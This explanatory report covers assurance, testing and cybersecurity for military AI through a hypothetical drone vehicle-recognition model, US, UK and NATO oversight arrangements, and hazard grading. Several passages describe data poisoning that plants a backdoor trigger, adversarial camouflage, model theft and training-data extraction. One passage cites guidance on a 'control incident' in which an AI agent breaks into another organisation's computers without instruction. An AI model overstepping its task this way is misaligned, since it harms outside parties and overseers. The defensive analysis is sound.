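# Assurance and Cybersecurity for Military AI Systems

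## What assurance and cybersecurity each have to show

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in video, sort surveillance data and support decisions in battle. Before such a system enters service, assurance specialists have to show that it behaves acceptably in its intended use, and cybersecurity specialists have to show that an enemy cannot corrupt it, steal it or shut it down. The first group comes from test and safety engineering and the second from network security, and people in one group do not always know what the other can prove.

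The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026). The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. It is hard to say whether six is a bad number, because a team with no risks to report may have a sound product or may not have looked for any.

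### The drone example

In a hypothetical case, a small, unarmed surveillance drone flies ahead of an army battalion and films the road. It carries a vehicle-recognition model trained on labelled photographs. The model draws a box around each vehicle and labels it as a missile launcher, another military vehicle or a civilian vehicle. An analyst at a ground station watches the video, checks the boxes with military labels and reports her conclusions to the battalion commander, who may order a strike, reroute the battalion or do nothing.

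If the model labels a civilian bus a launcher (a false alarm), a hurried analyst may agree with it, and the people on the bus may die. If it labels a launcher a civilian lorry (a miss), the battalion may drive into range. The analyst is a better guard against false alarms than against misses, because she checks the boxes labelled military and has no reason to recheck one labelled as a lorry. Putting a person between the model and the weapon therefore removes only some of the danger. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study of testing in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), similarly describes a wrong image label as a trivial error until it informs a targeting decision.

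### Safety, security, assurance and TEVV

A system is safe to the extent that it does not cause unintended harm, whether that harm comes from a cracked lens, a poor design, a tired operator or an enemy. The definition is limited to unintended harm because military systems are sometimes meant to cause harm.

Security protects a system against deliberate attacks. Specialists divide it into three properties. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot obtain the drone's video, its training photographs or the model itself. Integrity means that nobody can alter them without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. In the United States, security work leads to a formal decision called an authority to operate.

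Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what its users require in its intended use. In a short introductory guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) describes assurance as a compelling case for trustworthiness, but adds that such a case guarantees nothing. Dstl also wants evidence both for and against a system's trustworthiness. It says testers should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find no bad behaviour, they probably have not tried hard enough.

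The National Academies take their definition of trustworthiness from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. Tate calls a system trustworthy if it dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. In the example, the third condition makes the analyst and her workload relevant. Tate calls a system assured once the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The same drone, running the same software, could therefore count as assured for warning a convoy but fall well short for choosing targets.

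The evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation, which defence writers shorten to TEVV. Dstl separates the four activities as follows:

- A **test** checks one function against a pass mark, for instance whether the model finds a launcher in at least 95 of 100 photographs.
- An **evaluation** combines many tests with trial use to reach an overall judgement.
- **Verification** compares the product with its specification: did the developers build the thing right?
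- **Validation** compares the product with the user's need: did they build the right thing?

A drone could pass verification but fail validation if, for example, its specification requires 95 per cent accuracy at noon and the battalion moves at dusk.

### One misidentified vehicle, five properties

The US government's current vocabulary comes from *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. (Since an executive order of 29 September, US agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note on the order, explains that the legal definition stays the same for now and that agencies need not change earlier documents.) The table applies the memorandum's definitions of five properties to a single error in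 the invented example, where the model labels a missile launcher as a civilian lorry.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, in substance | How a lack of it could lie behind the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | The light is good and the launcher is a familiar type, yet the model misses it, and does so more often than the requirement allows |
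| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions | Snow covers the road, and accuracy collapses where a modest drop would have been tolerable |
| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives | The commander wants few misses, even at the price of more false alarms, but the developers cannot get the model to stop choosing "civilian" in doubtful cases |
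| Controllability | Being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, and to correct it when necessary | Misses continue for a week because nobody compares the labels with what was really on the road, or because nobody can withdraw the model |
| AI security | Protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability across all the layers of the technology, from design to deployment | An enemy has slipped doctored photographs into the training data, so that launchers with a certain roof marking come out as lorries |

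The analyst would see the same picture and the same wrong label in every row, but the remedies have little in common. Training on photographs of snow may fix a lack of robustness but will not fix a doctored data set. When performance drops, the people on duty do not yet know whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack, which may be why the White House uses one term, "AI incident response", for dealing with both.

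In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the US National Security Agency, treats the other four properties as dependent on security. A good argument for this is that if an intruder has altered the model since its last trial, the results of even a careful trial apply to a different model.

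The White House attaches no numbers to these definitions, so a programme has to set the "given conditions" and the required level of performance itself. Steerability fits a large language model, which people can direct towards many ends, better than it fits a recogniser with three labels. Nguyen reads it as steering to the commander's intent, which for the drone means little more than the balance between misses and false alarms. The memorandum's list of definitions omits safety, TEVV and assurance, although assurance is one of the policy's four pillars.

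### Expected conditions and chosen conditions

Assurance, in its everyday form, asks how often a system fails in the conditions that its users expect. Security asks what an opponent who gets to choose the conditions can make it do. Some simple notation brings out the difference. Let *D* be the mix of scenes that the drone will meet in its intended use, and let *A* be the set of changes that an opponent can afford to make, such as paint, netting or a doctored photograph. Then:

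- Assurance estimates the probability that the model is wrong on a scene *x* drawn at random from *D*.
- Security looks for the change *a* in *A* that makes the model most likely to be wrong on the scenes that the opponent cares about.

In an invented example, trials show that the drone's model mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles, launchers included. The drone films 1,000 vehicles a month, of which 20 are launchers. The battalion should therefore expect about 20 wrong labels a month, including an average of 0.4 missed launchers, or roughly one every two and a half months. Then the enemy discovers a roof pattern that makes the model label any launcher a civilian vehicle, and paints it on all 20. Missed launchers rise fiftyfold, from 0.4 to 20 a month. The other 980 vehicles still produce about 19.6 errors, so the overall error rate rises only from 2 per cent to just under 4. A supervisor who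 watches that rate might attribute the rise to bad weather.

The two questions also call for different evidence. Testing on a thousand more random scenes narrows the estimate of the error rate by a calculable amount. A thousand failed attacks show only that these testers, with their time and ideas, found no successful attack, and someone else may still find one. A spare system also helps less against an attacker than against chance faults. Two models that each miss 2 per cent of launchers, independently of each other, would both miss the same one 0.04 per cent of the time, but a roof pattern that fools one may well fool the other. Dstl recommends checking redundant systems for this kind of common weakness, for instance where both were trained on the same data.

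Some successful attacks cause no misidentified vehicles, at least at first. An enemy who copies the model can privately test camouflage against it for months without causing the drone to make any errors, so counting errors would not reveal the theft.

Assurance in the wide sense includes security, since meeting an enemy is part of the intended use of any military system. Dstl's scheme places hostile inputs inside the "operational domain", the inputs that a system should expect in service, and the White House lists confidentiality, integrity and availability among the things its assurance pillar has to deliver. The two jobs still need separate methods, even where one word covers both, because nobody can put a stable probability on what the enemy will do. A test report showing that a model is weak in fog does not make fog more likely, but an enemy who learns of the weakness will wait for fog,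 and the mix of scenes that the testers assumed will no longer hold.

### Why learned models make both jobs harder

In conventional software, engineers break a requirement into smaller ones and write code for each, so they can usually trace a failed test to particular lines. The developers of the drone's model write no rule for recognising a launcher. They collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. Because the model's behaviour comes from the data, it may learn to treat sand as a sign of a launcher if most of the launchers in the photographs stand on sand.

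No complete specification exists for such a model, because nobody can describe how a launcher looks from above at every angle, in every light and under every sort of netting. That is also why the task needs a learned model. Dstl observes that the training data ends up containing much of the requirements, in an imprecise form. Another part is in the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. A formula that counts every mistake equally gives a missed launcher the same weight as a jeep labelled as a launcher, which is surely not what the commander wants.

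This weakens verification, which needs a specification to check against. It also weakens repair, because a failed test gives developers little idea of what to change. The chip-maker NVIDIA, whose safety engineers briefed the National Academies on self-driving cars, assumes that any AI component can fail in some way and that no known formal method can demonstrate its correctness. Dstl's partial answer is to concentrate on what a system must always or never do. Testers can at least try to break a rule such as "Never give a military label to a vehicle with a red cross on its roof."

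Unfamiliar inputs are another problem. The National Academies regard it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The drone's model must choose one of three labels, so it will assign one even to an object that fits none of them, such as a combine harvester. Dstl admits that it is not always easy to decide whether a new scene is close enough to the training photographs for the label to deserve any trust. A high test score holds only for the test data, so a score from ten thousand sunny-day photographs doesn't show how the model performs in other weather. Dstl asks instead for coverage that makes sense in context, with similar numbers of images from each kind of weather.

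Attackers can exploit the same features. Because a learned system's behaviour comes from data, altering a small part of that data can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Because no specification defines the correct output for every image, changes too slight for a person to notice can make the system mislabel an image it would otherwise get right. Dstl also warns that someone who can run a deployed model a fairly small number of times may recover a worrying amount of its training data. Learned systems also have the ordinary flaws of software.

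### Narrow and general-purpose models

The drone's model does one job, every photograph has a right answer, and the model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Testers can therefore finish their work and attach the results to a particular version.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has many uses, and its supplier updates it often. A staff officer might have one summarise the drone's reports on Monday and compare two routes on Tuesday. Testers cannot list all its uses in advance, and many of them have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same report may have hardly a sentence in common. Frequent updates are a separate problem because Dstl's rule is that any change to data, algorithm or hardware calls for new tests, and a supplier may release a new version before the tests on the old one are complete. Meanwhile, the White House wants national security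 staff to have the most advanced models "without delay".

Even a narrow model can become outdated, because roads, seasons and enemy vehicles change. The National Academies expect developers to retrain fielded models as conditions shift. The owner of a narrow model can at least choose when to change it and knows which job to test again. With a general-purpose model, the supplier may choose when to change it, and an update that improves one use can make the model worse at another that nobody thought to test.

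### Use at the right time

Dstl's guide presents assurance as a way to avoid both using a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, and using it too late, when the opportunity has gone. This usefully corrects the idea that assurance exists to hold things up. If the battalion gets the drone before anyone has tried it in snow, people may die because of something it misses. Holding the drone back for another year of trials can also lead to deaths, because the battalion will be driving the same road with nobody looking ahead.

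How much evidence is enough depends partly on exposure, by which Dstl means how many systems are in use and for how long. Suppose that the drone's model makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 flying hours. A ten-hour trial of a single drone would probably not reveal the problem, because the expected number of errors is only 0.01. Two hundred drones running the same software for 500 hours a year each would make about 100 such errors a year. This calculation applies to errors that arise by chance. An enemy who has found a weakness in the model can exploit it in all 200 drones at the same time, so the stakes for security rise faster with fleet size than flying hours do. Dstl acknowledges that the level of assurance proportionate to a given level of risk is still an open question, and that AI developers have to argue the point case by case because AI lacks the agreed good practice of older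 technologies.

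## Organising assurance alongside a defence AI programme

If developers have to argue case by case that an AI system is fit for use, a programme needs people to gather the evidence, people to judge it and someone with the power to refuse approval. These people usually work in different offices and join at different times, while the developers keep changing the system.

### Five appointments and when to make them

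Titles vary between countries, but five roles recur.

| Role | What this person decides | When to appoint | Likely cost of a late appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | What to build or buy, in what order and with what money | At the start | The contract gives the government no right to inspect the model or its data |
| Safety authority | Whether the programme has found its hazards and dealt with them well enough | Before engineers settle what the system may do unaided | A redesign costs too much, so the remedy shrinks to a warning in the manual |
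| Authorising official | Whether the cybersecurity risk of running the system is acceptable | Before the programme chooses its data, suppliers and hosting | Nobody can reconstruct where the data came from |
| Independent testers | What the evidence shows about performance in realistic use | While users and engineers write the requirements | A requirement turns out to be untestable, or the season for a trial has passed |
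| Commander | Whether to use the system with the risk that remains | While the operating conditions can still change, and again before each new use | The commander accepts limits that the unit cannot keep to |

In the invented drone example, suppose the contractor photographs vehicles from April to September and delivers a trained model in February. Testers join in March and ask how the model performs in snow, but the contractor has no photographs of vehicles in snow and can't take any until the next snow falls in December. If the testers had joined the previous September, a camera crew could have taken those photographs that winter.

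An authorising official who also joins in March asks where the photographs came from. If the contractor bought a third of them from a reseller and kept no record of which ones, nobody can rule out doctored images, and the contractor may have to retrain the model on a new set. Retraining produces a different model, so appointing the official late can force the programme to repeat tests it has already run, including safety tests that were done on time.

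Appointing testers early also has drawbacks. Testers who help to write the requirements may come to see the product as partly their own. The best protection is probably a separate line of command, so that testers can sit beside the developers while somebody else pays and promotes them. Early involvement also commits scarce specialists to projects that never reach the field.

Pentagon policy doesn't reliably involve testers early. In December 2025 GAO, the congressional audit office, compared the department's test policies with leading practices in product development, which include involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. The policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices. The policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding, mostly did not, and these two routes account for most weapons spending.

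### The American offices

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads on AI policy for the Department of Defense (DoD). It absorbed several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and parts of Project Maven. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, CDAO writes the guidance on responsible use, and the services and agencies carry it out. CDAO therefore does not approve each system, so a service could follow the guidance poorly on a project without CDAO having an occasion to stop it.

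DoD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continue, and most documents about it still use the old name.

An earlier change, in August 2025, probably matters more. The head of CDAO had reported to the deputy secretary of defense, but began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. In MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, a defence official said the move would create "a powerful innovation engine" and add no layers of review. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the same under secretary a "barrier removal" team. According to the War Department's account of his speech, the barriers include testing and authority to operate, and the team can waive requirements that are not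 in statute. One under secretary now oversees both the office that writes the guidance on responsible AI and a team that can waive rules that slow AI down. This may settle disputes quickly, but it leaves the guidance without a separate advocate at the top.

Confusion over duties predates the current administration. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in November 2024 that CDAO was late with its AI policy and with the plan for implementing its adoption strategy. The delay left other offices unsure what CDAO was responsible for and caused confusion between CDAO and the Chief Information Office, which handles the department's networks and their security. Assurance and cybersecurity were therefore split between two headquarters offices, with no settled policy defining the boundary between them.

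The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees trials in which ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests of how much damage weapons do and how well they withstand attack. Congress created the office in 1983 and made it answer to both the defense secretary and Congress. The services run the trials, while DOT&E reviews their plans and results and reports on whether the weapon works. This makes it the closest thing the Defense Department has to an independent judge of performance.

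The National Security Agency (NSA) set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help defend AI systems against theft and tampering. The centre gives advice but does not sign authorities to operate. In October 2026 the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center" helped to write federal guidance on incidents in AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This is almost certainly the AI Security Center under the government's new terminology. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA also has a leading part in a voluntary programme for testing companies' models, though its deputy director would not say which companies take part.

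The new guidance shows how the jobs of safety and security staff can overlap. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a cybersecurity incident the system is the target, whereas in what the agencies call a control incident the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, for instance when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers without instruction. If a programme has made only its security staff responsible for incidents, there may be nobody on duty who understands the model. The NSA is itself reorganising, and ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the changes include a mission centre for AI, with full operation planned for January 2027.

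### Directive 3000.09

DoD Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It also requires realistic testing, with further tests after significant changes.

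Under the January 2023 edition, most such weapons need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

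Reviewing a weapon before development is sensible for the reasons in the table above, since officials can still ask for a different design. But whether a product needs this review depends on what it is at the time, and the invented drone would not need it because it is unarmed. If the army later connected the drone's labels to a small armed drone that attacks without an operator's decision, the combination would need approval. Senior officials would then consider the recogniser for the first time, long after the contractor had chosen its training photographs.

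In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the revision the pivotal near-term product of the memorandum. No report of the revised directive's release had come to light by early December.

That silence is weak evidence that no update exists. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public learned of the change only when Bloomberg obtained the document in June. According to the Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that department AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical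 decisions. Both accounts can be true, since the doctrine describes possible future systems and the official described present practice, but the directive would have to govern any move from present practice to those systems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) sees a more basic gap in the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

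### NSPM-11's orders on assurance and testing

The memorandum also set a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October 2026, for two documents. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Pentagon, the director of the NSA and the director of national intelligence are to write both. The first is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, which is to set baseline security practices. The second is a set of standard TEVV methods that takes account of different levels of classification.

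Neither had appeared publicly by early December. The White House is to review the TEVV methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret even when complete. Secrecy would be reasonable for tests that an enemy could prepare for, but suppliers without clearances would then have to build systems to a standard they cannot read.

The choice of authors also matters because two of the three represent intelligence agencies. The strategy's stated content is security practice, although its title includes assurance. The Pentagon can still bring in DOT&E or the services' safety offices. If it does not, the strategy may cover how to protect a model in detail but include little on whether the model can distinguish a launcher from a lorry. Until the TEVV methods appear, each service can keep using its own, and one may reject a test report that another would accept. Nguyen and Horowitz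 read the memorandum as treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The deadlines offer an early check on that reading, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the department has met them.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report is the best public evidence on how the American arrangement works in practice, though its sample is only ten projects, drawn from ten parts of DoD: the five main services, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and three defence agencies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025.

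The questions concerned "Responsible AI", DoD's name for its approach to making AI trustworthy. A memorandum of 2021 set out six principles, or tenets, covering matters such as governance, testing and the workforce, and a plan of 2022 turned them into 64 lines of effort. The main answers were as follows:

- Nine of the ten organisations had established oversight bodies in their guidance or had taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.
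- Four said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets.
- Seven said that they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six wanted more sharing of resources and good practice.

The "don't know" answers are less alarming if the projects were young, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some were at an early stage. But a programme has to pay in advance for the data links and staff that monitoring needs, so somebody ought to know the answer even on an early project. The four projects without matching requirements are harder to excuse, because testers mostly check what is in the requirements. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum and do not have the force of a department instruction.

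GAO warns against generalising from ten cases. CDAO officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the sample covers less than 3 per cent. The survey also took place before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the department's priorities. The survey shows that these gaps occur, but not how common they are.

The findings about CDAO itself do not depend on the sample. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 CDAO had filled three, and officials said it was unlikely to fill the rest while it was restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete. This count gives a minor document the same weight as a major testing tool, so finishing 35 lines does not necessarily mean that more than half the work is done.

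The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other work, including guidance on generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Air Force officials, who were building their own oversight structure during the gap, had trouble learning what others were doing. Most of GAO's survey also took place during the gap, which may have made the answers worse. Full staffing would not resolve two other complaints. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

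DoD accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Military Times quotes Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, as telling a hearing in May 2025 that the department had no shortage of people in charge but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The council's lack of a charter supports his point, but the division, with only three of its ten posts filled, would struggle even if its duties were clear.

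DoD has also not fully identified which of its staff work on AI, so a headquarters can hardly plan how many testers or security specialists its AI projects will need. In response to an earlier recommendation, officials planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said they needed more money to finish. GAO had received no further information by September 2025.

### The cuts to operational testing

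DOT&E lost far more people than CDAO's small division ever had. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, and ended its contractor support. In his memorandum, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year.

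The table gives the authorised civilian posts that GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

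The June column adds up to 30 and the January column to 45. The May column adds up to only 89, perhaps because it leaves out posts in directorates that the reorganisation closed. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of those directorates dealt with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's title suggests that new methods for testing AI would have belonged there.

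The recovery to 45 posts has been uneven. Cyber assessment is back to nine of its ten posts, while land warfare has five of its 19. DOT&E has therefore nearly restored its capacity to examine how well AI systems withstand hackers, but it has much less capacity than before to examine how they perform with troops in the field.

DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Its oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload still grew, from about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to 5.8 when posts were fewest and 3.8 after the partial recovery. These ratios are rough, because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff.

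GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight, although they had also streamlined some processes. The officers who assess programmes said that they had taken on more of them, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had risen. They lost access to test data for about two months when the support contract stopped. These officers have a stake in the matter, since their colleagues lost their jobs, but few people are better placed to see what the office leaves unread. GAO reported no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. However, few such cases are likely to appear within a year, and an office with fewer assessors is also less likely to find them.

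AI projects may also escape this oversight because the law that sets DOT&E's duties explicitly covers major programmes but does not mention the middle tier. In February 2026 DOT&E's list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A project as small as the invented drone would probably have stayed off the list even if DOT&E had been fully staffed, and would depend on its own service's testers.

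Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its statutory work. In a letter of 12 August 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Democratic members of the armed services committees argue that DoD is breaking this rule and ask for the analysis behind the cuts. They also say that the services are reducing their own test capabilities. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* presents the department's acquisition reforms as a chance to adapt by combining tests and using data from a system's whole life. This could save effort, but it would still require people to analyse the data.

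By 31 July DoD had also removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from public view. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them. The concern is plausible, since language models are good at collecting scattered facts. But the removal also hides the evidence from taxpayers and outside engineers, and adversaries presumably still have copies of reports that were public for years.

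A planned Autonomous Warfare Command may soon change who buys and fields autonomous systems. Hegseth plans for the four-star command to bring together the military's drone efforts and start work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want acquisition powers and "service-like authorities", and that the secretary may delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. None of the milestones she lists concerns testing or safety. If one commander both buys a system and accepts its remaining risk, two of the five roles in the first table will have the same incentive to field it, which makes independent testers more important.

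### The British arrangement

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on named individuals. Its rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies across the ministry and the armed forces. Major defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are accountable for how projects follow the ministry's ethical principles and report on this in annual statements. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people.

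JSP 936 adds to existing duties on safety and security. In fields such as aviation, British forces already appoint "duty holders", commanders who are personally responsible for risks to life in the activities they control. In 2023 the ministry began replacing separate security accreditation near the end of a project with Secure by Design, which makes the project's senior owner responsible for cyber risk throughout. In the United States, an authorising official outside the project normally decides whether to accept that risk. This official does not need the project to succeed, but the British approach makes it harder to postpone security until the end.

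A named officer also gives auditors someone to question, which the American tenets do not. But the officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, so the annual statement is a form of self-assessment. A year is also a long interval for a general-purpose model, which the supplier may update several times between statements.

Outside assessors are a possible remedy, and the British government wants a private market in them. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, counting all sectors, and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. The main argument for using such firms in defence is that a ministry that cannot hire enough specialists could share them with banks and hospitals. Methods that work in one industry might also carry over to another.

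Using outside assessors raises practical problems. They need security clearances and access to secret data, which few firms have, and a firm that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Buyers also have trouble telling good assessors from bad ones while the field lacks settled standards. The ministry could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the assessor itself, but it would then need enough expertise to judge the assessor's work. The commander cannot delegate the decision to accept the remaining risk to a contractor.

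### What NATO adds

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles of responsible use, including reliability and governability. Governability means being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board works on turning the principles into practical tools. The revised strategy of 2024 calls for a shared network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that draws on the test centres of DIANA, the alliance's programme for supporting new defence technology.

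The practical gain would be reciprocity, meaning one ally could accept another's test results without repeating the tests. Allies would have to agree on the operating conditions as well as the method, since a trial in Norwegian snow proves little about how a system will perform in a Spanish summer. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each government still has to find its own testers and decide which commander accepts the risk.

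## Analysing hazards and threats and building the assurance case

A commander who accepts the remaining risk of an AI system needs to know what that risk consists of and why anyone thinks it tolerable. Engineers and security specialists can work this out in six steps, though they usually go round them more than once:

1. State what the system is for and the conditions in which people may use it.
2. List the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unintended harm.
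3. List the threats, meaning adversaries who could make the system fail, and the openings they have.
4. Join the two lists, so that the deliberate causes of each hazard stand beside the accidental ones.
5. Turn the result into requirements that testers can check.
6. Argue in writing, from evidence, that the system meets them.

For the invented drone, the statement of use might read: "The drone films surfaced roads ahead of a battalion, in daylight and without snow, and an analyst checks every military label before anyone acts on it." Each condition narrows the work that follows, and the battalion has to keep to it. If the drone later flies at night, the old analysis no longer covers it. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of recommendations for governments, calls for a new hazard analysis before a force takes a system into a new operational context.

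### Severity and probability

American engineers take much of their method from *MIL-STD-882E*, the Defense Department's standard for system safety, which dates from 2012. They record each hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can open. They then grade the "mishap" it could cause, meaning an event that results in unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. The grade combines severity with probability, as in this table, where meeting any one threshold is enough to put a mishap in a column. (The standard also has thresholds for environmental damage.)

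| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Death or permanent total disability | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | At least one lost working day | No lost working day |
| Financial loss | $10 million or more | $1 million to under $10 million | $100,000 to under $1 million | Under $100,000 |
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
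| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard has gone altogether. Training and warnings can never justify it.

A false launcher label on a bus could lead to deaths, so its severity is catastrophic and only its probability is open to argument. Suppose one wrongful strike occurs every 100,000 flying hours. A single drone that flies 2,500 hours in its life would cause 0.025 such strikes, which fits "remote" (unlikely, but possible in the life of an item) and gives a serious risk. A fleet of 200 drones would cause five, which fits "occasional" (will occur several times in a fleet) and gives a high risk. The standard describes each level both for one item and for a fleet,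 so an engineer could defend either grade. A high risk normally needs a more senior signature than a serious one, so a programme manager in a hurry may choose to assess a single drone.

A missed launcher is harder to classify. If the battalion drives into range and soldiers die, a strict reader could call the miss a performance shortfall rather than a mishap, because the enemy intended the deaths. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* by borrowing the standard's definitions of hazard and mishap and widening "harm" to include damage to the mission. Their definition suits AI better, since much of the harm a recogniser does comes from what it fails to detect.

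Once engineers have graded a risk, the standard ranks the remedies in order of preference. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard by choosing another design. If that is not possible, they should alter the design to reduce the risk. The next choices are devices that interrupt the chain of events, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic and critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone. Telling the analyst to look carefully is a procedure, so it should not be the only protection for the people on the bus.

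### The edition in force

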